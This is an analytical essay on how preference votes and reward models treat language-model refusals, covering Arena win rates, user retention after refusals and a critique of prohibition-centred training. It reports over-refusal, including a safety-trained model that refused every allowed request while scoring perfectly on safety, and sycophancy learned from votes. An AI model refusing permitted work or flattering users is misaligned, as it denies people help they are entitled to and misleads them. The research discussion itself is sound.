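A regulator could set the same limit for all developers, but uniform rules could strengthen the commercial developers' market position, according to Kireyev and Vitorino (2025) in *User preferences for large language model refusals*. They estimated a model of users' choices from Arena's votes and found that stricter moderation by the commercial developers let weaker open models compete for risky requests.

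### How refusals fare in votes

Policy and preference data also distort each other. Nobody votes on candidates that the guard model removes, so votes can't be used to find mistaken removals. If the operator later decides to allow vitamin doses, the reward model will have been trained on few or no votes on such answers. Even open voting sites have little data on risky requests. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), a paper on Arena's early votes, reports that a moderation tool flagged about 3% of requests as unsafe.

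The refusals that people see do badly in preference comparisons. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, trained a classifier to sort the answers in nearly 50,000 Arena comparisons, and it was 88% accurate. Its categories include ethical refusals, which cite safety, law or morals, and technical refusals, which cite something the model can't do. Disclaimers are a separate category for answers that add a caution but still attempt the task.

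| Kind of answer | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Ethical disclaimer | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% |

Ethical refusals won only 4% of the time against normal answers. Excluding ties, they won 8 of every 59 comparisons overall, which corresponds to a Bradley–Terry gap of about 1.85. If a forbidden answer outscores a refusal by a similar amount, a penalty weight of 1 is too small to make the refusal win, even when the guard model is certain that the answer is forbidden.

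Some of these votes were probably justified. OpenAI's moderation tool left 70% of the prompts that drew an ethical refusal unflagged, including jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Refusals won 11% of the time on flagged prompts and 7% on unflagged ones. But a general moderation tool would probably not flag a parent's question about paracetamol, which the health service has good reason not to answer in full.

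The wording of a refusal affects how people react to it. Longer ethical refusals did better in Pasch's data, perhaps because they gave reasons or alternatives. In the user study *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), people reacted most negatively to direct refusals and least negatively to partial compliance. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) reports that explanations raised satisfaction with refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 when refusals were rare. So the leaflet answer, which explains when to wake the child, should lose the health service fewer votes than a bare refusal would.

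Preference votes don't measure whether users leave a conversation. In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) compared conversations in which a model refused a request with ones in which the same model answered a nearly identical request. Models choose their words partly at random, so much of the difference in whether they refused or answered should be due to chance. In 7 of the 13 cases with precise enough data, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. The other 6 showed no clear effect.

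The comparison matters because people who send risky requests tend to leave early anyway. For the model Koala-13b, adjustment shrank the raw gap from 21 points to a statistically uncertain 3. The estimates could still be wrong if something else about a request affects both the refusal and what the user does next. They also come from older models on research sites.

The estimate for GPT-3.5 Turbo was positive but uncertain, and Kireyev attributes it to persistent users. After a refusal, 78% of their non-empty messages repeated or escalated the request. An operator would count these messages as signs of satisfaction if it measured continued conversation, but as model failures if it measured repeated questions.

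The strictest models are the hardest to study. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of risky requests, and its refusals were so predictable that Kireyev had too few comparable answers for a precise estimate.

People's dislike of refusals can bias a router against a model. Suppose the strong and cautious models both satisfy 90% of people on ordinary questions and 50% on dose questions. If half of the cautious model's requests are dose questions and the strong model gets none, the cautious model's overall approval rate is 70% and the strong model's is 90%. A router that learns from the overall rates will move ordinary questions away from the cautious model, even though both models do equally well on them.

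Replacing people with AI judges changes the bias without removing it. Pasch (2025) found in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* that language models rate ethical refusals much more favourably than users do. Training a model on AI judges' ratings could make it too ready to refuse.

*WildReward* (2026), which trains a reward model on users' reactions, tries to separate the two kinds of complaint. A language model classes each refusal as justified if the request was harmful and false if it wasn't. The health service would have to change this check to use its own policy, because the standard version would probably class the parent's question as harmless and the missing dose as a fault. The service could then keep complaints about correct refusals out of the preference data and send the rest to whoever maintains the rules.

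### Should training rest on prohibitions?

If votes are so unreliable about limits, developers might do better to rely on them less. Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, a position paper without new experiments, argues that training should centre on prohibitions. The argument goes like this:

1. Whether one answer is better than another depends on who is asking and why, and on many qualities that affect one another, such as detail, tone and accuracy.
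2. A vote between two answers squeezes all of this into one choice and loses most of it. Agreement with the user survives, because people associate it with quality, so models that learn from votes become sycophantic. More votes can't fix this.
3. A prohibition either applies or it doesn't, and people can check it without knowing everything that users want.
4. Each new prohibition removes some answers and never brings any back. With enough prohibitions, almost any answer that remains is acceptable.
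5. Developers should therefore concentrate on what people reject, and use preferences only for qualities such as helpfulness, creativity and tone.

Cheng's best evidence is Negative Sample Reinforcement, a method that penalizes wrong reasoning but never rewards correct reasoning. It matched standard methods on mathematics tests, but mathematics problems have answer keys, and the method relies on the model already having good alternatives. Suppose 60% of the strong model's answers to the fever question state a dose, 30% only say to ask a pharmacist, and 10% explain when to wake the child. If doses are forbidden, 75% of the remaining answers are curt and 25% are useful, and the model can't learn from policy D's prohibitions that the useful ones are better.

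Other examples in the paper aren't purely negative. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization learns from answers labelled desirable as well as undesirable. Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model on written principles, includes instructions that Mu and colleagues paraphrase as "choose the response that is less harmful". This instruction is a comparison, and it leaves the definition of harm to the model.

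Prohibitions are also harder to apply than Cheng suggests. On SafePyramid, even the strongest models often failed to name the exact set of broken rules, especially when the rules had exceptions. Exceptions also undermine the claim that adding a prohibition never makes a forbidden answer allowed again, since D2 allows a pharmacist a dose that D1 forbids. Cheng could reply that "no doses except to pharmacists" is a single prohibition, but whether it applies depends on who is asking, which is the same problem Cheng sees in preferences.

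The crowd workers in Dai and colleagues' study agreed with each other slightly less about safety (66.5%) than about helpfulness (69.0%). This isn't a clean test of Cheng's third premise, because the workers were ranking answers rather than checking them against a rule. The cost model was more accurate at telling safe answers from unsafe ones (85% to 96%) than at ranking answers by harm (74% to 76%), which gives the premise some support.

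Over-refusal is a more serious problem for the argument. A refusal breaks almost no prohibition, so a model can still refuse everything no matter how many prohibitions a developer adds. Mu and colleagues' first model trained with human safety labels refused every allowed request in the test, because the data had too few examples that marked such refusals as bad. It still got a "perfect" safety score. A developer can add the rule "do not refuse allowed requests", but a vague, useless answer satisfies that too. Ruling out useless answers requires a judgment of what is helpful, which Cheng leaves to preferences.

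What people reject also differs from what a policy forbids. In Pasch's table, Arena's voters rejected ethical refusals more than any other kind of answer. A model trained on their rejections would learn to stop refusing. The man who doubles his blood-pressure tablets may well reject the answer that corrects him. But votes do not always favour agreement. The reward models that Shapira and colleagues tested favoured correction on most prompts.

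Cheng's narrower proposal, to learn safety and helpfulness separately, has better support. When Dai and colleagues asked crowd workers for one overall preference instead of two separate ones, agreement among the workers fell to 61.7%, and the model trained on those preferences was much less harmless than the one trained with Safe RLHF.
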